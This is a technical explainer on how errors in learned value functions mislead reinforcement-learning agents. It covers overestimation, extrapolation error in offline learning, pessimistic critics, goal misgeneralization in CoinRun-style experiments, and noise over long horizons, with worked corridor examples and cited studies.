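*Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates* (Fox, Pakman and Tishby, 2015) describes how the loss from noisy value estimates depends on the gap between the true values of the best action and the alternatives. When the gap is small, the agent often chooses wrongly but loses little, and when it is large, mistakes are serious but rare. The expected loss peaks when the gap is about as large as the noise. The paper notes an exception for actions that lead to a region whose values bootstrapping has inflated. Such an action can look best even when its true value is far lower, because the error in that region is much larger than ordinary noise.

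G-learning counters overestimation by replacing the hard maximum in the target with a soft one. The soft maximum starts close to an average over the actions and sharpens towards the hard maximum as the estimates improve. This keeps the target from relying too early on the action with the highest estimate, which may be highest only because of noise.

### Actions missing from the data

An agent that acts on its own estimates tries the actions it overestimates. Suppose a critic in the corridor wrongly gives left in C a value of 1.2, and a backup has already raised right in B to $0.9 \times 1.2 = 1.08$. The agent in C goes left. With a learning rate of 1, the value of left in C drops to $0.9 \times 1.08 = 0.972$. Going right again from B lowers the value of right in B to 0.875, and a second trip left lowers left in C to 0.787. This is below the 0.9 for right in C, so the agent goes back to C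 and on to the exit. Fox and colleagues describe this as a loop in which an overestimate attracts exploration and the new experience then removes it.

The loop breaks in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed dataset and cannot try actions itself. Suppose the data contain only straight runs to the right. No transition updates the value of left in C, but the target for right in B takes a maximum that includes it. The value of left in C therefore stays at 1.2, and training brings right in B to 1.08 and right in A to 0.972. A critic network estimates values for missing actions by generalizing from the actions it has seen. Because the target uses the highest estimate, it is especially likely to use the value of a missing action when that value is too high.

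Scott Fujimoto, David Meger and Doina Precup named this problem extrapolation error in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2019). They trained the actor-critic method DDPG on data from another DDPG agent controlling a simulated one-legged hopper, under three conditions:

- The learner received all the experience that the other agent had collected during a million steps of training with strong exploration noise.
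- Both agents trained at the same time on the same growing buffer, but only one of them controlled the hopper.
- The learner received a million steps from a fully trained agent that did not explore.

In all three conditions, the learner did considerably worse than the agent that had produced the data. The concurrent condition is the most informative, because the two agents used the same algorithm and data and differed only in which one controlled the hopper. With expert data, the learner soon came to prefer actions the expert never took, its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn the task.

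Georg Ostrovski, Pablo Samuel Castro and Will Dabney isolated the role of control in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They based their setup on a 1963 experiment in which one kitten walked around while carrying another in a gondola, so that both saw similar scenes but only one controlled its movement. In the "tandem" version, two Double DQN agents have the same architecture and settings but start with different weights. Only the active agent plays, but both train on the same batches in the same order. Across 57 Atari games, the passive agent usually ended far behind the active one, and in many games it learned very little.

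They also copied a trained agent, froze the original's policy, and let the copy continue learning from the data that the original generated. The copy soon played much worse. Overestimation through the maximum is not the whole explanation. The gap persisted when the passive agent took its target values from the active one, and passive learners also declined when they regressed on observed returns, with no maximum and no bootstrapping. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney attributed the problem mainly to function approximation combined with a fixed, narrow set of data. A weight change that fits the recorded actions also changes the estimates for other actions, and the passive agent cannot test those estimates by acting on them. Letting it generate some of its own data narrowed the gap.

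### Keeping the maximum away from bad estimates

One remedy restricts the maximum to actions like those in the data. BCQ, the method of Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, trains a generative model to imitate the actions in the dataset. It samples ten actions from the model, adjusts each slightly with a second network, and takes the one that the critic scores highest. Li, Zhou and Levine apply the same principle when they sample action chunks from an imitation network. With either method, the agent can choose the best of the actions in the data, but it cannot discover one unlike them.

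Another remedy is pessimism, which lowers the values of uncertain actions so that they seldom win. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), by Aviral Kumar, Aurick Zhou and colleagues, adds a penalty to the usual training loss:

$$\alpha\left( \log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)} - Q(s, a_{\text{data}}) \right)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The first term is a smooth version of the maximum, so reducing it lowers the values of the actions that currently score highest. The penalty also subtracts the value of the recorded action, so reducing the penalty raises that value.

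Pessimism can also come from training several critics with different initial weights and using the lowest estimate for each action. Training brings the critics' estimates together for common actions but leaves them scattered for rare ones, so taking the lowest mainly penalizes rare actions. If ten critics have independent normal errors with standard deviation $\sigma$, the lowest estimate is on average $1.54\sigma$ below their mean. Critics trained on the same data tend to share some errors, so the actual protection is weaker. Pessimism can also keep an agent from trying a good action. In the earlier example, an agent with a pessimistic value for the button in cell A would never press it.

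Another approach limits how large a wrong estimate can get. The last layer of a critic typically computes $Q(s,a) = w \cdot \phi(s,a)$, where $w$ is a vector of weights and $\phi$ is the output of the hidden layers. For unfamiliar actions, $\phi$ can become very long. Layer normalization rescales a layer's activations to a fixed mean and spread, which limits the length of $\phi$ to some constant $k$, so $|Q(s,a)| \le k\,\lVert w \rVert$ for every action, familiar or not. Philip Ball, Laura Smith and colleagues used this argument in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2023) to justify normalizing their critics. The bound helps prevent extremely large estimates but does not guarantee a correct ranking. In the corridor example, capping every value at 1, the highest possible return, would lower left in C from 1.2 to 1, which is still above right at 0.9.

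### Whether a stronger maximum helps

When the critic is imperfect, scoring more candidates can find a better action but also overestimate its value by more. Suppose the candidates' true values have a standard deviation of 1, and so do the critic's errors. On average, the best-scoring of 4 candidates is truly 0.73 better than a typical candidate, but the critic rates it 1.46 better. With 18 candidates, these figures rise to 1.29 and 2.57. This favours scoring more candidates when acting than when computing targets, as QMLE does with 1,000 and 100 respectively.

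Taking the maximum over more actions can make the decision worse when the critic's errors are larger for unfamiliar actions. Suppose one familiar action has a true value of 1, which the critic estimates exactly, and each unfamiliar action has a true value of 0 and an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.5. With one unfamiliar action, there is a 2% chance that its estimate is higher than the familiar action's. The chance that at least one estimate is higher rises to 21% with ten unfamiliar actions and 90% with a hundred, even though the critic is fairly accurate for each action taken separately.

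Looking ahead with a model can offset some of the critic's errors. The bound for one-ply search with state values is $2\gamma e/(1-\gamma)$. With exact lookahead over $\ell$ steps, the $\gamma$ in the numerator becomes $\gamma^\ell$, because the value estimate enters only after $\ell$ steps. For three steps and $\gamma = 0.99$, this lowers the bound by only about 2% compared with one step. Chess programs gain far more from search. They know the rules exactly, and when a search reaches checkmate, they can use the actual result of the game instead of an estimate.

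In robot control the model is also learned, and the results are less encouraging. As mentioned earlier, adding search made the agent MR.Q perform worse. Chang and colleagues found that its model's predictions were about as accurate as those of TD-MPC2, which benefits from search, so they point to a mismatch in training instead. Search picks the actions that go into the replay buffer, while the training targets evaluate the actions of a separate actor network. The critic therefore often has to score actions that are rare in its data, as in offline learning. Using search for the targets too would avoid this, but it would take far too much computation.

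With search added, MR.Q's critic overestimated the agent's actual return in nearly every environment. Search improved the score in only one of 17 tasks, a simulated four-legged "ant", where the overestimation was lowest. This is only a correlation, so Chang and colleagues also tested a remedy. Their agent MRS.Q keeps the search but uses the lowest of ten critics' estimates, in the training targets and when it compares sequences. The table gives average scores after a million steps. Gym scores are relative to TD3, and the others are returns divided by 1,000.

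| Benchmark | MR.Q | MR.Q with search | MRS.Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gym locomotion | 1.46 | 0.67 | 1.54 |
| DeepMind Control Suite | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| HumanoidBench, no hands | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| HumanoidBench, with hands | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.58 |

MRS.Q also differs from MR.Q in a few other settings, but the critics account for much of the gain. Going back to two critics lowered the score by 0.63 on Gym and by 0.40 on the humanoid with hands. Keeping all ten but averaging them during the search lowered the Gym score by 0.33. On the DeepMind Control Suite, where rewards are frequent and episodes don't end early, the number of critics hardly mattered, and MRS.Q still scored slightly below MR.Q without search. So a stronger maximum over a flawed critic can help, provided the critic is pessimistic about unfamiliar actions, but it doesn't help on every benchmark.

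More data may not remove the problem. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025), Seohong Park, Kevin Frans and colleagues trained offline agents on datasets up to 1,000 times the usual size, and many methods still levelled off well below the best possible performance. Their experiments suggest that the main obstacle is the length of the task. In a long task, value estimates are passed back from the reward through many bootstrapped targets, and each can add error. Methods that shorten this chain scaled much better. The action chunks described earlier also shorten it.

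## When a wrong value function is pursued consistently

An agent with a wrong value function can still act efficiently. If training has spread an overestimate to the surrounding states, the greedy agent can take the shortest route to the overvalued state from far away, as it would to a real reward.

### How an error becomes a destination

Suppose the entry for left in A is stuck at 2 while the rest of the corridor table trains, although pushing against that wall earns nothing. This can happen offline if the data include every move except that one, because nothing then corrects the entry. The highest value in A is 2, so updates set left in B to $0.9 \times 2 = 1.8$, left in C to $0.9 \times 1.8 = 1.62$, and left in D to 1.458. Right in D keeps its correct value of 1, which is lower, so the agent turns away from the exit even when it stands next to it, walks to A and pushes against the wall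 forever.

Suppose training finishes correctly and someone then overwrites the same entry with 2. The other seven entries are still correct, so an agent that starts in B, C or D walks to E. Only an agent that starts in A gets stuck.

| Cell | Right, error during training | Left, error during training | Right, error after training | Left, error after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.62 | 2 | 0.729 | 2 |
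| B | 1.458 | 1.8 | 0.81 | 0.6561 |
| C | 1.3122 | 1.62 | 0.9 | 0.729 |
| D | 1 | 1.458 | 1 | 0.81 |

When training propagates an error to other states, the values around it form a slope. Each step towards A leads to a state worth about 11% more, and the agent climbs the slope by comparing two numbers in each cell. An error that hasn't propagated has no slope around it, so it affects only choices in its own state. With a one-ply search over state values, a wrong value also misleads the agent in neighbouring states, and here each further move of lookahead extends the error's reach by one cell.

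An error can leave its state only through transitions that enter that state. If the data consist of straight runs to the right, no transition ends in A, and the 2 stays where it is. The error must also outweigh what the agent could get elsewhere. In a deterministic environment with no rewards on the way, an entry with the wrong value $q$ attracts the agent from a state $s$ that is $d$ steps away if

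$$\gamma^{d}\, q > V^*(s)$$

In the corridor, the agent stays in A only if $q$ exceeds 0.729. It goes left from B only if $q$ exceeds 0.9, from C only if $q$ exceeds 1.111, and from D only if $q$ exceeds 1.372. With an entry of 1, the agent would therefore go left from A and B and toward the exit from C and D. The distance from which the entry attracts the agent grows quickly with the discount factor. If no real return exceeds 1, the discounted value of an entry of 2 is larger than that of any alternative from up to 6 steps away when $\gamma = 0.9$, and from up to 68 steps away when $\gamma = 0.99$.

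A reader cannot tell from the finished table that the 2 is a mistake. The table's implied reward is 1 for entering E, 0.2 for each push against the wall in A, and 0 for everything else, so a corridor that really gave these rewards would produce the same eight numbers. When the error appears after training, the implied reward also includes a penalty of 1.144 for stepping from B into A, which keeps the agent away from the wall.

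The propagated error would not show up in the training loss either, because every transition in the data already matches its target and the only mismatch is in the move that the data lack. The unpropagated error does show up, because left in B has the value 0.6561 and a target of 1.8. Resuming training on the same data would close that gap, and the error would start to spread.

*The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes this process in agents trained on a fixed dataset and on short simulated runs that start in recorded states. Some states occur only at the end of these runs. Their values enter the training targets, but no update corrects them, so overestimates spread as they do with actions missing from the data. Training failed in this way even with error-free dynamics, so a bad model cannot be the only cause. The agents also appeared to seek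 out these states. In the corridor, A would be such a state if every simulated run started in B, C or D and lasted one step.

### A cue that stops predicting reward

A critic can also give misleading values after training in which all its values were correct. Suppose a network is trained on pictures of the corridor in which the exit always has a red door, and it learns to compute values from the distance to that door. If someone paints the exit grey and hangs a red door on the wall beside A, the network outputs the mirror image of the correct table. It values moving left at 1 in A, 0.9 in B, 0.81 in C and 0.729 in D, so the agent walks left from every cell.

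With the stuck entry, bootstrapping made the errors in different cells consistent with each other. Here the shared cue makes them consistent, because every cell's value depends on the same door.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) defines this kind of change formally. A level is "distinguishing" if pursuing a proxy, a stand-in for the true goal such as the red door, leads to different behavior there than pursuing the true goal. A shift is "proxy-distinguishing" if a fraction $\alpha$ of the training levels and a larger fraction $\beta$ of the levels in use are distinguishing. The case of most interest has $\alpha$ close to 0 and $\beta$ close to 1, so training rarely penalizes pursuing the proxy, but the difference appears on almost every level in use.

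Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first demonstrations of this failure in deep reinforcement learning. They say it requires training varied enough for the agent to learn robust skills, and a proxy that tracks the reward in training but not afterwards. They add that an agent is more likely to learn a proxy that is simpler than the real goal or that occurs more often.

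Their game of keys and chests shows how values can give rise to a proxy. The agent earns a reward for each chest it opens, and opening a chest uses up a key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key led to a reward. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Keys had been valuable only because they opened chests, just as D in the corridor is valuable only because it leads to E.

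### The critic in CoinRun

The best-known of these experiments uses CoinRun, a platform game with procedurally generated levels. The agent starts on the left, has to avoid enemies and obstacles, and gets its only reward from touching a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels, always with the coin at the far right next to a wall. When they then moved the coin to random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

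In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the training and tested the agent on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them. A program that just kept moving or jumping right at random got it in 55.50%, so the agent collected most of its coins by accident. In one level, the agent jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin in view behind it.

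Langosco and colleagues trained their agents with PPO, an actor-critic method in which the critic estimates the state value $V$. PPO makes an action more probable when it turns out better than the critic predicted. To find out what the critic had learned, the researchers gave it 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. The critic's output was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. Maps of the pixels that influenced the output highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin.

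They then made the end wall permeable, so that the agent could run through it. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, where the coin had always been in training. An actor that followed the critic would have stopped there or come back after passing through, but the agent kept running right in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall. Instead of learning to get the coin, the critic had learned to value the wall and the actor had learned to move right.

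The critic and the actor generalized differently even though both were small networks on top of the same image-processing network. Langosco and colleagues infer that the two have different inductive biases: they tend to learn different solutions when several fit the data.

### What carries over to a greedy agent

In the experiment with the 950 images, nothing in the training levels separated the coin from the end of the level. The same ambiguity would affect a critic trained by Q-learning on those levels. The critic might resolve it differently, but the greedy agent would have no other component to correct the result.

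The permeable-wall experiment is weaker evidence about greedy agents, because the actor chose its moves without consulting the critic. The actor ran through the wall, which shows that a trained actor can pursue a wrong goal that its own critic doesn't value. Nobody ran a version in which the same critic controlled the agent through an exact one-ply search, but that agent would probably stay at the wall or return to it, and so consistently pursue a different wrong place.

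A critic could also be very accurate about which parts of a level are valuable and still rank the moves wrongly, because the values of different moves can be very close. The CoinRun agents used $\gamma = 0.999$, so a wasted move and its reversal lowered the value by only 0.2%. *Per-Domain Generalizing Policies* (2026) documents this kind of failure in networks that learned action values from optimal plans for small planning problems. The networks tended to predict the same value for every action in a state, which made the greedy choice random. The paper adds terms to the training loss to fix this.

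Recent work gives reasons to expect critics to generalize worse than actors. Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO agents with separate actor and critic networks on Procgen, the set of games that includes CoinRun. They measured how much information each network's internal representation contained about which training level the agent was in. Compared with a shared network, this amount was 20% lower for the actor and 35% higher for the critic.

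Their explanation is that a value depends on everything that can still happen in a level, while the best action often depends on much less. They illustrate this with an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line and accepts or rejects each one. The agent can choose correctly if it knows whether the current part is defective, but to predict its return it needs to know how many parts remain, which differs between levels. An agent that saw only the information needed for that prediction could do no better than reject every part.

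The critics in that study estimated $V$, whereas a greedy agent's $Q$ network has to represent both the return and the differences between actions, so it can't drop the level-specific information the way a separate actor can.

*WCM* (2026), a paper on robot-control models that take images and language as input, removed the critic's influence by fixing its value at zero for every observation. When the versions with and without a critic performed comparably on familiar tasks, the one without did better on unfamiliar tasks. The paper suggests, but does not claim to have proved, that the critic caused overfitting. An actor can be trained without a critic, but a greedy agent whose values were all zero would have no basis for preferring one action to another.

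Two other results show what a critic may output when it can't tell situations apart. In *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (2026), agents balanced a pole in two levels with different gravity. Critics with a separate output for each level learned different values for the starting state, while a critic shared between the levels settled on a value in between. Conservative Q-learning makes a critic pessimistic about unfamiliar actions, but this evidently doesn't guarantee low values for unfamiliar states. In *State Combinatorial Generalization In Decision Making With Conditional Diffusion Models* (2025), a critic trained with this method and tested on a simulated roundabout gave combinations of elements missing from its data much the same values as familiar situations, which the paper interprets as a sign of memorization.

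A critic's design also affects how well it generalizes. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) compared a generative language-model critic with a conventional discriminative one on increasingly unfamiliar data. The generative critic's error was modestly lower on familiar data but more than 50% lower on AIME24, a set of competition mathematics problems.

### How consistent the pursuit can be

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, measured how consistently agents pursue wrong goals across many situations. They trained 108 PPO agents in small mazes to reach an object of one colour and shape, such as a red cross, and then trained most of them again with a different object. They then tested every agent in mazes with two objects, running 100 episodes for each of the 276 possible pairs of 24 objects, and recorded which object the agent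 reached first.

Training had not rewarded any preference between such objects. Still, Brown and Young could summarize each agent's choices by giving every object a score and assuming that a larger difference in scores made the choice more certain. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted the more frequent choice in the remaining quarter 89.73% of the time. The agents tended to choose objects that shared their goal's shape over those that shared its colour, and preferences from the first round of training persisted after the second. The result shows that consistent preferences can emerge in deep reinforcement learning without being rewarded, but because these agents also had actors, it does not show that a critic alone would produce them.

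An agent needs varied training to pursue a wrong goal consistently. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) trained Rainbow, an improved DQN, and the actor-critic method A2C to cross a bridge over lava in a single layout. When the bridge moved by one cell, both agents behaved erratically, with average returns of −72.5 and −78.5 respectively. They had not learned a general bridge-crossing skill that they could apply to a wrong goal.

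The right kind of variety in training can also remove the wrong goal. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly increased how often the agent went for it. A maze game where the reward was a piece of cheese needed more variety. Agents trained with the cheese always in the top right corner went to that corner wherever the cheese was. When Langosco and colleagues varied the cheese's position over larger and larger regions around the corner, the agents continued to use location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

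### Telling pursuit from breakdown

An agent that walks to the wrong place and an agent that has stopped functioning may both score zero. To distinguish them, Langosco and colleagues used a test that Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, had proposed. The test compares two ways of describing a system from its behaviour. A device is a rule that maps inputs to outputs, such as "turn right at a wall". An agent has a goal and mostly takes the best actions for reaching it. If $\tau$ is the observed path and both descriptions are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

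$$P(\text{agent} \mid \tau) = \frac{p_{\text{agent}}(\tau)}{p_{\text{agent}}(\tau) + p_{\text{device}}(\tau)}$$

Here $p_{\text{agent}}(\tau)$ is the probability of the path averaged over candidate goals and rates of random mistakes, and $p_{\text{device}}(\tau)$ is its probability averaged over candidate rules. The better description is the one that predicts the path more accurately without spreading its probability over too many possibilities.

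Orseau and colleagues tried the test on a triangle that moves through a grid with four balloons. The candidate goals were the balloons, and the candidate rules depended only on the last move and the kind of cell ahead. The test classified running in circles and turning at walls as device behaviour, with a probability of almost 1. It classified going straight to a balloon as agent behaviour, and did the same for reaching one in 66 steps when 36 would have been enough, because no simple rule leads to a balloon that is hard to reach. It gave random movement a 0.08 probability of coming from an agent, since neither description predicted the movement well.

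The corridor is too simple for the test. An agent that starts in D and walks left to A makes three moves. If it aims for A but errs with an unknown probability $\varepsilon$, uniform on $[0, 1]$, the path has probability $\int_0^1 (1-\varepsilon)^3\, d\varepsilon = 1/4$. A device that goes left with an unknown probability whenever the cell ahead is empty also gives the path a probability of 1/4, so the test returns 0.5. In a maze, the simple rules fail because reaching one place from many starting points requires different moves in front of similar-looking cells.

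Langosco and colleagues compared four kinds of behaviour on a 20 × 20 grid in which every accessible cell was a candidate goal. The middle columns give the negative logarithm of the path's probability, so a lower number means a better description.

| Behaviour | As an agent | As a device | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path to a goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
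| Shortest path to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Shortest path to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |
| Random moves, except on one memorized route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |

In the second row, the agent competently heads for the wrong place, and in the last, its behavior breaks down. Langosco and colleagues use this contrast to define goal misgeneralization, which occurs when an agent gets low reward in the new situation but its paths are, on average, more probable under the agent description than under the device description.

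These paths came from a script, not from trained agents. They show that the test can separate the two failures when the difference is clear, but they provide no evidence about how often either happens. Langosco and colleagues did not apply the test to the CoinRun agents, and note that it is hard to choose a sensible set of goals for a complex environment and that the computation soon becomes intractable.

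The verdict also depends on the candidate rules. A table listing the right move for every cell of the grid would reproduce the second row's paths exactly, but it was not a candidate, because the candidate devices could see only the cell ahead. Orseau and colleagues accept that the answer is relative to an observer's assumptions. They also note that a purely reactive system can be naturally described in terms of goals. For example, the policy network of the Go program AlphaGo plays well without search, and saying that it aims to win at Go takes far less space than listing its weights.

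In a large maze, a greedy agent with a propagated error would behave as in the second row. It would take the shortest path to one worthless cell from every starting point affected by the error, and the test would very probably classify it as having that cell as its goal. If the error had not propagated, the agent would go to the real exit from everywhere except the faulty cell.

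## When value errors break pursuit apart

An error confined to one table entry can trap the agent in a loop as well as hold it in place. Suppose the entry for left in B in the correct corridor table is overwritten with 0.9 after training has ended. The agent now moves left in B, because 0.9 is higher than the 0.81 for right. It still moves right in A, which brings it back to B, so it moves between the two cells forever. From C or D it still walks to the exit, because those rows haven't changed.

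### A loop and the reward that fits it

Like any table, this one is optimal for its implied reward. Subtracting the discounted value of the next cell from each entry gives 1 for entering E, 0.2439 for leaving B to the left, and −0.081 for entering B from either side. Every other move earns zero. An agent that starts in B collects 0.2439, pays 0.081 one step later, and repeats this every two steps, so its discounted total is

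$$\frac{0.2439 - 0.9 \times 0.081}{1 - 0.9^2} = \frac{0.171}{0.19} = 0.9$$

which is the overwritten entry.

Repetition doesn't rule out the loop as the agent's goal, since a night watchman who walks back and forth between two doors has a goal. The charge for entering B gives more reason to doubt this. Without it, the loop would be worth 1.28 from B, 1.16 from C and 1.04 from D, while the exit is worth 0.9 from C and 1 from D. An agent that maximized the bonus alone would therefore turn back even when next to the exit. The charge brings the value of turning left in C back down to its old 0.729, below the 0.9 for turning right, and the charge appears only because the neighbouring entries didn't change.

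A simpler reward also fits the faulty agent's behavior. Entering E gives 1, each step from B to A gives a bonus, and every other step gives 0. If the bonus is between about 0.154 and 0.19, the optimal agent shuttles between A and B when it starts in either of them, and goes to E when it starts in C or D. Finding a reward that fits proves little, because it is easy to do in a corridor this small.

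Disturbing the agents makes them easier to tell apart. If one action in ten is random, an agent moves against its greedy choice one time in twenty.

| Agent | Greedy moves in A, B, C, D | Average steps from B to the exit |
|---|---|---|
| Correct table | right, right, right, right | 3.3 |
| Left in B overwritten with 0.9 | right, left, right, right | 44 |
| Optimal for 1 at the exit and 0.2439 per step from B to A | right, left, left, left | about 15,700 |
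| Entry of 2 in A, propagated in training | left, left, left, left | about 153,000 |

A single accidental step to the right frees the faulty agent, because its greedy moves in C and D lead to the exit, whereas the last two agents head back after nearly every accident. So the faulty agent is merely stuck, and its implied reward reflects one wrong entry. If it resumed learning, it would soon escape. With a learning rate of 0.5, its first step left from B would lower the entry from 0.9 to about 0.778, and it would go right on its next visit to B.

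### Noise that changes and noise that stays

Errors can also affect every entry at once. Suppose that at each step a fresh normal error with a standard deviation of 0.1 disturbs every score in the corridor. The difference between two scores then has an error with a standard deviation of 0.141, and the agent moves right with these probabilities:

| Cell | Action gap | Probability of moving right |
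|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0729 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.1539 | 0.86 |
| C | 0.171 | 0.89 |
| D | 0.19 | 0.91 |

The agent sometimes makes a wrong move, but it always reaches the goal. From A it takes 5.4 steps on average instead of four, and its expected return is about 0.64 instead of 0.729. Each wrong move adds a step or two, and the errors are drawn again for the next comparison.

If the errors are instead drawn once and left in the table, each row favours right with the same probability as before, but the agent now needs all four rows to favour right at the same time. One wrong row traps it, either against the wall in A or in a loop with the cell to the left. All four rows favour right with probability $0.697 \times 0.862 \times 0.887 \times 0.910 \approx 0.48$, so more than half of these agents never leave, and their average return from A is about 0.35. Fresh errors of the same size average out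 along the path, but a fixed error makes the agent repeat the same wrong move at every visit.

A frozen network has errors of the second kind, since it always gives the same output for the same input. But in a game where the agent rarely sees exactly the same screen twice, the error may differ from one screen to the next and act more like fresh noise. The chess networks that switched between winning lines faced a similar situation, with several moves tied near 100%.

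### Too far away to tell the actions apart

The table of probabilities shows that the agent is least reliable in A, although the wall there accounts for part of this. In a longer corridor, a cell that is $k$ steps from the exit and not next to the wall has the values $\gamma^{k-1}$ for right and $\gamma^{k+1}$ for left. The gap between them is

$$\gamma^{k-1}(1-\gamma^2)$$

and it shrinks as $k$ grows. With the same fresh noise of 0.1, the agent moves in the right direction with these probabilities:

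| Steps from the exit | $\gamma = 0.9$ | $\gamma = 0.99$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.910 | 0.556 |
| 10 | 0.699 | 0.551 |
| 20 | 0.572 | 0.546 |
| 50 | 0.503 | 0.534 |

A higher discount factor preserves more of the reward's value far from the exit, but it narrows the gap in value between good and bad moves close to the exit, because wasting two steps there reduces the return by less. No discount factor avoids the problem. With a reward of 1 at the exit, even the best discount factor for each distance gives a gap of only about 0.037 at 20 steps and 0.015 at 50.

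Removing the discount doesn't help if the errors grow with distance. *Diffusion Subgoal Planning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a model in which every step has a reward of -1 and the value of a position is minus its distance to the goal. The values of the positions on either side of the agent then differ by 2 at any distance. The model also makes the noise proportional to the value, because in practice errors tend to grow with distance. If the noise is 10% of the value, comparing the two positions gives the right direction 92% of the time at 10 steps from the goal, 61% at 50 and 56% at 100.

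Something similar happens in learned critics. Ahn, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Option-aware Temporally Abstracted Value for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that learn from recorded data to reach any given position in a simulated maze. The method they examined, HIQL, learns one value function and uses it to train two policies. A high-level policy proposes a subgoal some way ahead, and a low-level policy chooses the actions to reach it. They compared the learned values with the true ones along near-optimal paths of 250 to 2,000 steps. The two matched closely near the goal. Beyond a certain distance from it, the learned values no longer rose steadily towards the goal, so a state further along the right path often had a lower learned value than the current one.

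The comparison helps explain an earlier test, in which an oracle replaced the high-level policy and always supplied a nearby subgoal on the shortest path. Without the oracle, HIQL succeeded in less than 20% of attempts on many of the eight maze tasks, and with it HIQL succeeded in around 90%. The low-level policy had learned from the same value function, which evidently worked well at short range. These agents act through trained policies, not an argmax. But the policies are trained by comparing values, and a greedy agent would choose actions by the same kind of comparison.

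*Occupancy Reward Shaping* (2026) tested the role of noise more directly by adding random errors, proportional to the value, to the backups along five expert paths through a giant maze, with $\gamma = 0.99$. When the only reward came at the goal, even small errors disturbed the steady rise of the values, and the disturbance increased with the length of the task. *Flattening Hierarchies with Policy Bootstrapping* (2025) notes that with sparse rewards and discounting, it is nearly impossible to determine accurately whether one action is better than another for reaching a distant goal.

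Bootstrapping adds its own errors. Park and colleagues, whose offline agents stopped improving despite a thousandfold increase in data, built a small test to isolate this effect. Their "combination lock" has between 256 and 4,096 states in a row, each with one correct and one wrong action. A wrong action sends the agent back to the start, and every step gives a reward of −1 with no discounting. They trained one DQN with ordinary one-step targets and another whose targets summed 64 recorded rewards before adding a value estimate. The two networks had similar temporal-difference errors, but the one-step network's value estimates were much further from the true values, and this gap grew with distance from the end. Larger networks and lower learning rates helped little or not at all.

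Because the lock has no discounting, its result concerns accumulated error, not shrinking gaps. The gaps still make matters worse, because a wrong action sets the agent back about as many steps as it has advanced. Mistakes therefore lose the fewest steps, and are hardest to detect, near the start, where the value errors are largest. Xu, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning*, likewise warn that the values of early states can be badly wrong even when the training loss is small.

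Longer targets pass through fewer estimates, but each extra step follows what the recorded agent did, which may not have been the best action. Xu and colleagues note that no fixed number of steps suits a whole trajectory. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that learning from segments of a fixed length can make optimal and suboptimal policies indistinguishable, even in simple deterministic environments with unlimited data.

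A greedy agent therefore pursues a reward only within a limited range. Close to the reward, the gaps between action values are large enough to guide it. Further away, it drifts until it happens to come within range or a fixed error traps it.

### Values that assume an impossible policy

The errors so far could have any cause. Another kind comes from taking the maximum in each backup, even when data are plentiful and the environment has no randomness. Each backup chooses the best action in the next state, one state at a time. If the network is too small to assign the highest values to all those actions at once, the backups add up the returns of a policy the agent can never follow. Lu, Schuurmans and Boutilier (2018) named this error delusional bias in *Non-delusional Q-learning and Value Iteration*.

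Their first example has four states and two actions, which can be called "stop" and "continue". There is no discounting, and the critic has only two weights, $w_1$ and $w_2$:

| State | Effect of stop | Score of stop | Effect of continue | Score of continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pays 0.3, then jumps to 4 one time in ten and otherwise ends | $w_2$ | moves to 2 | $0.8\,w_1$ |
| 2 | ends | 0 | moves to 3 | $0.8\,w_1$ |
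| 3 | ends | 0 | moves to 4 | $-w_1$ |
| 4 | ends | $w_2$ | pays 2 and ends | $-w_1$ |

Continuing in every state earns 2. But the critic gives continuing the higher value in state 2 only if $w_1$ is positive, and in state 3 only if $w_1$ is negative, so no greedy agent with this critic can continue in both states. The best such an agent can do is stop in state 1 and continue in state 4, which earns $0.3 + 0.1 \times 2 = 0.5$. The weights $w_1 = -2$ and $w_2 = 0.5$ produce this behaviour.

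Q-learning doesn't find them. Lu and colleagues have the agent take each action half the time, so it sees every transition, and the weights settle near $w_1 = -0.235$ and $w_2 = 0.279$. The learned values in state 4 are 0.279 for stopping and 0.235 for continuing, so the agent passes up the reward of 2 and earns 0.3.

The problem starts with the update for the move from state 2 to state 3. Its target is the best score in state 3, $-w_1 = 0.235$ for continuing. The score being updated is $0.8\,w_1 = -0.188$, so the update raises $w_1$. This lowers $-w_1$, which is the score both for continuing in state 3 and for collecting the reward in state 4. The update therefore moves the agent towards continuing in state 2, using a target calculated as if the agent will continue in state 3, but the two choices are incompatible.

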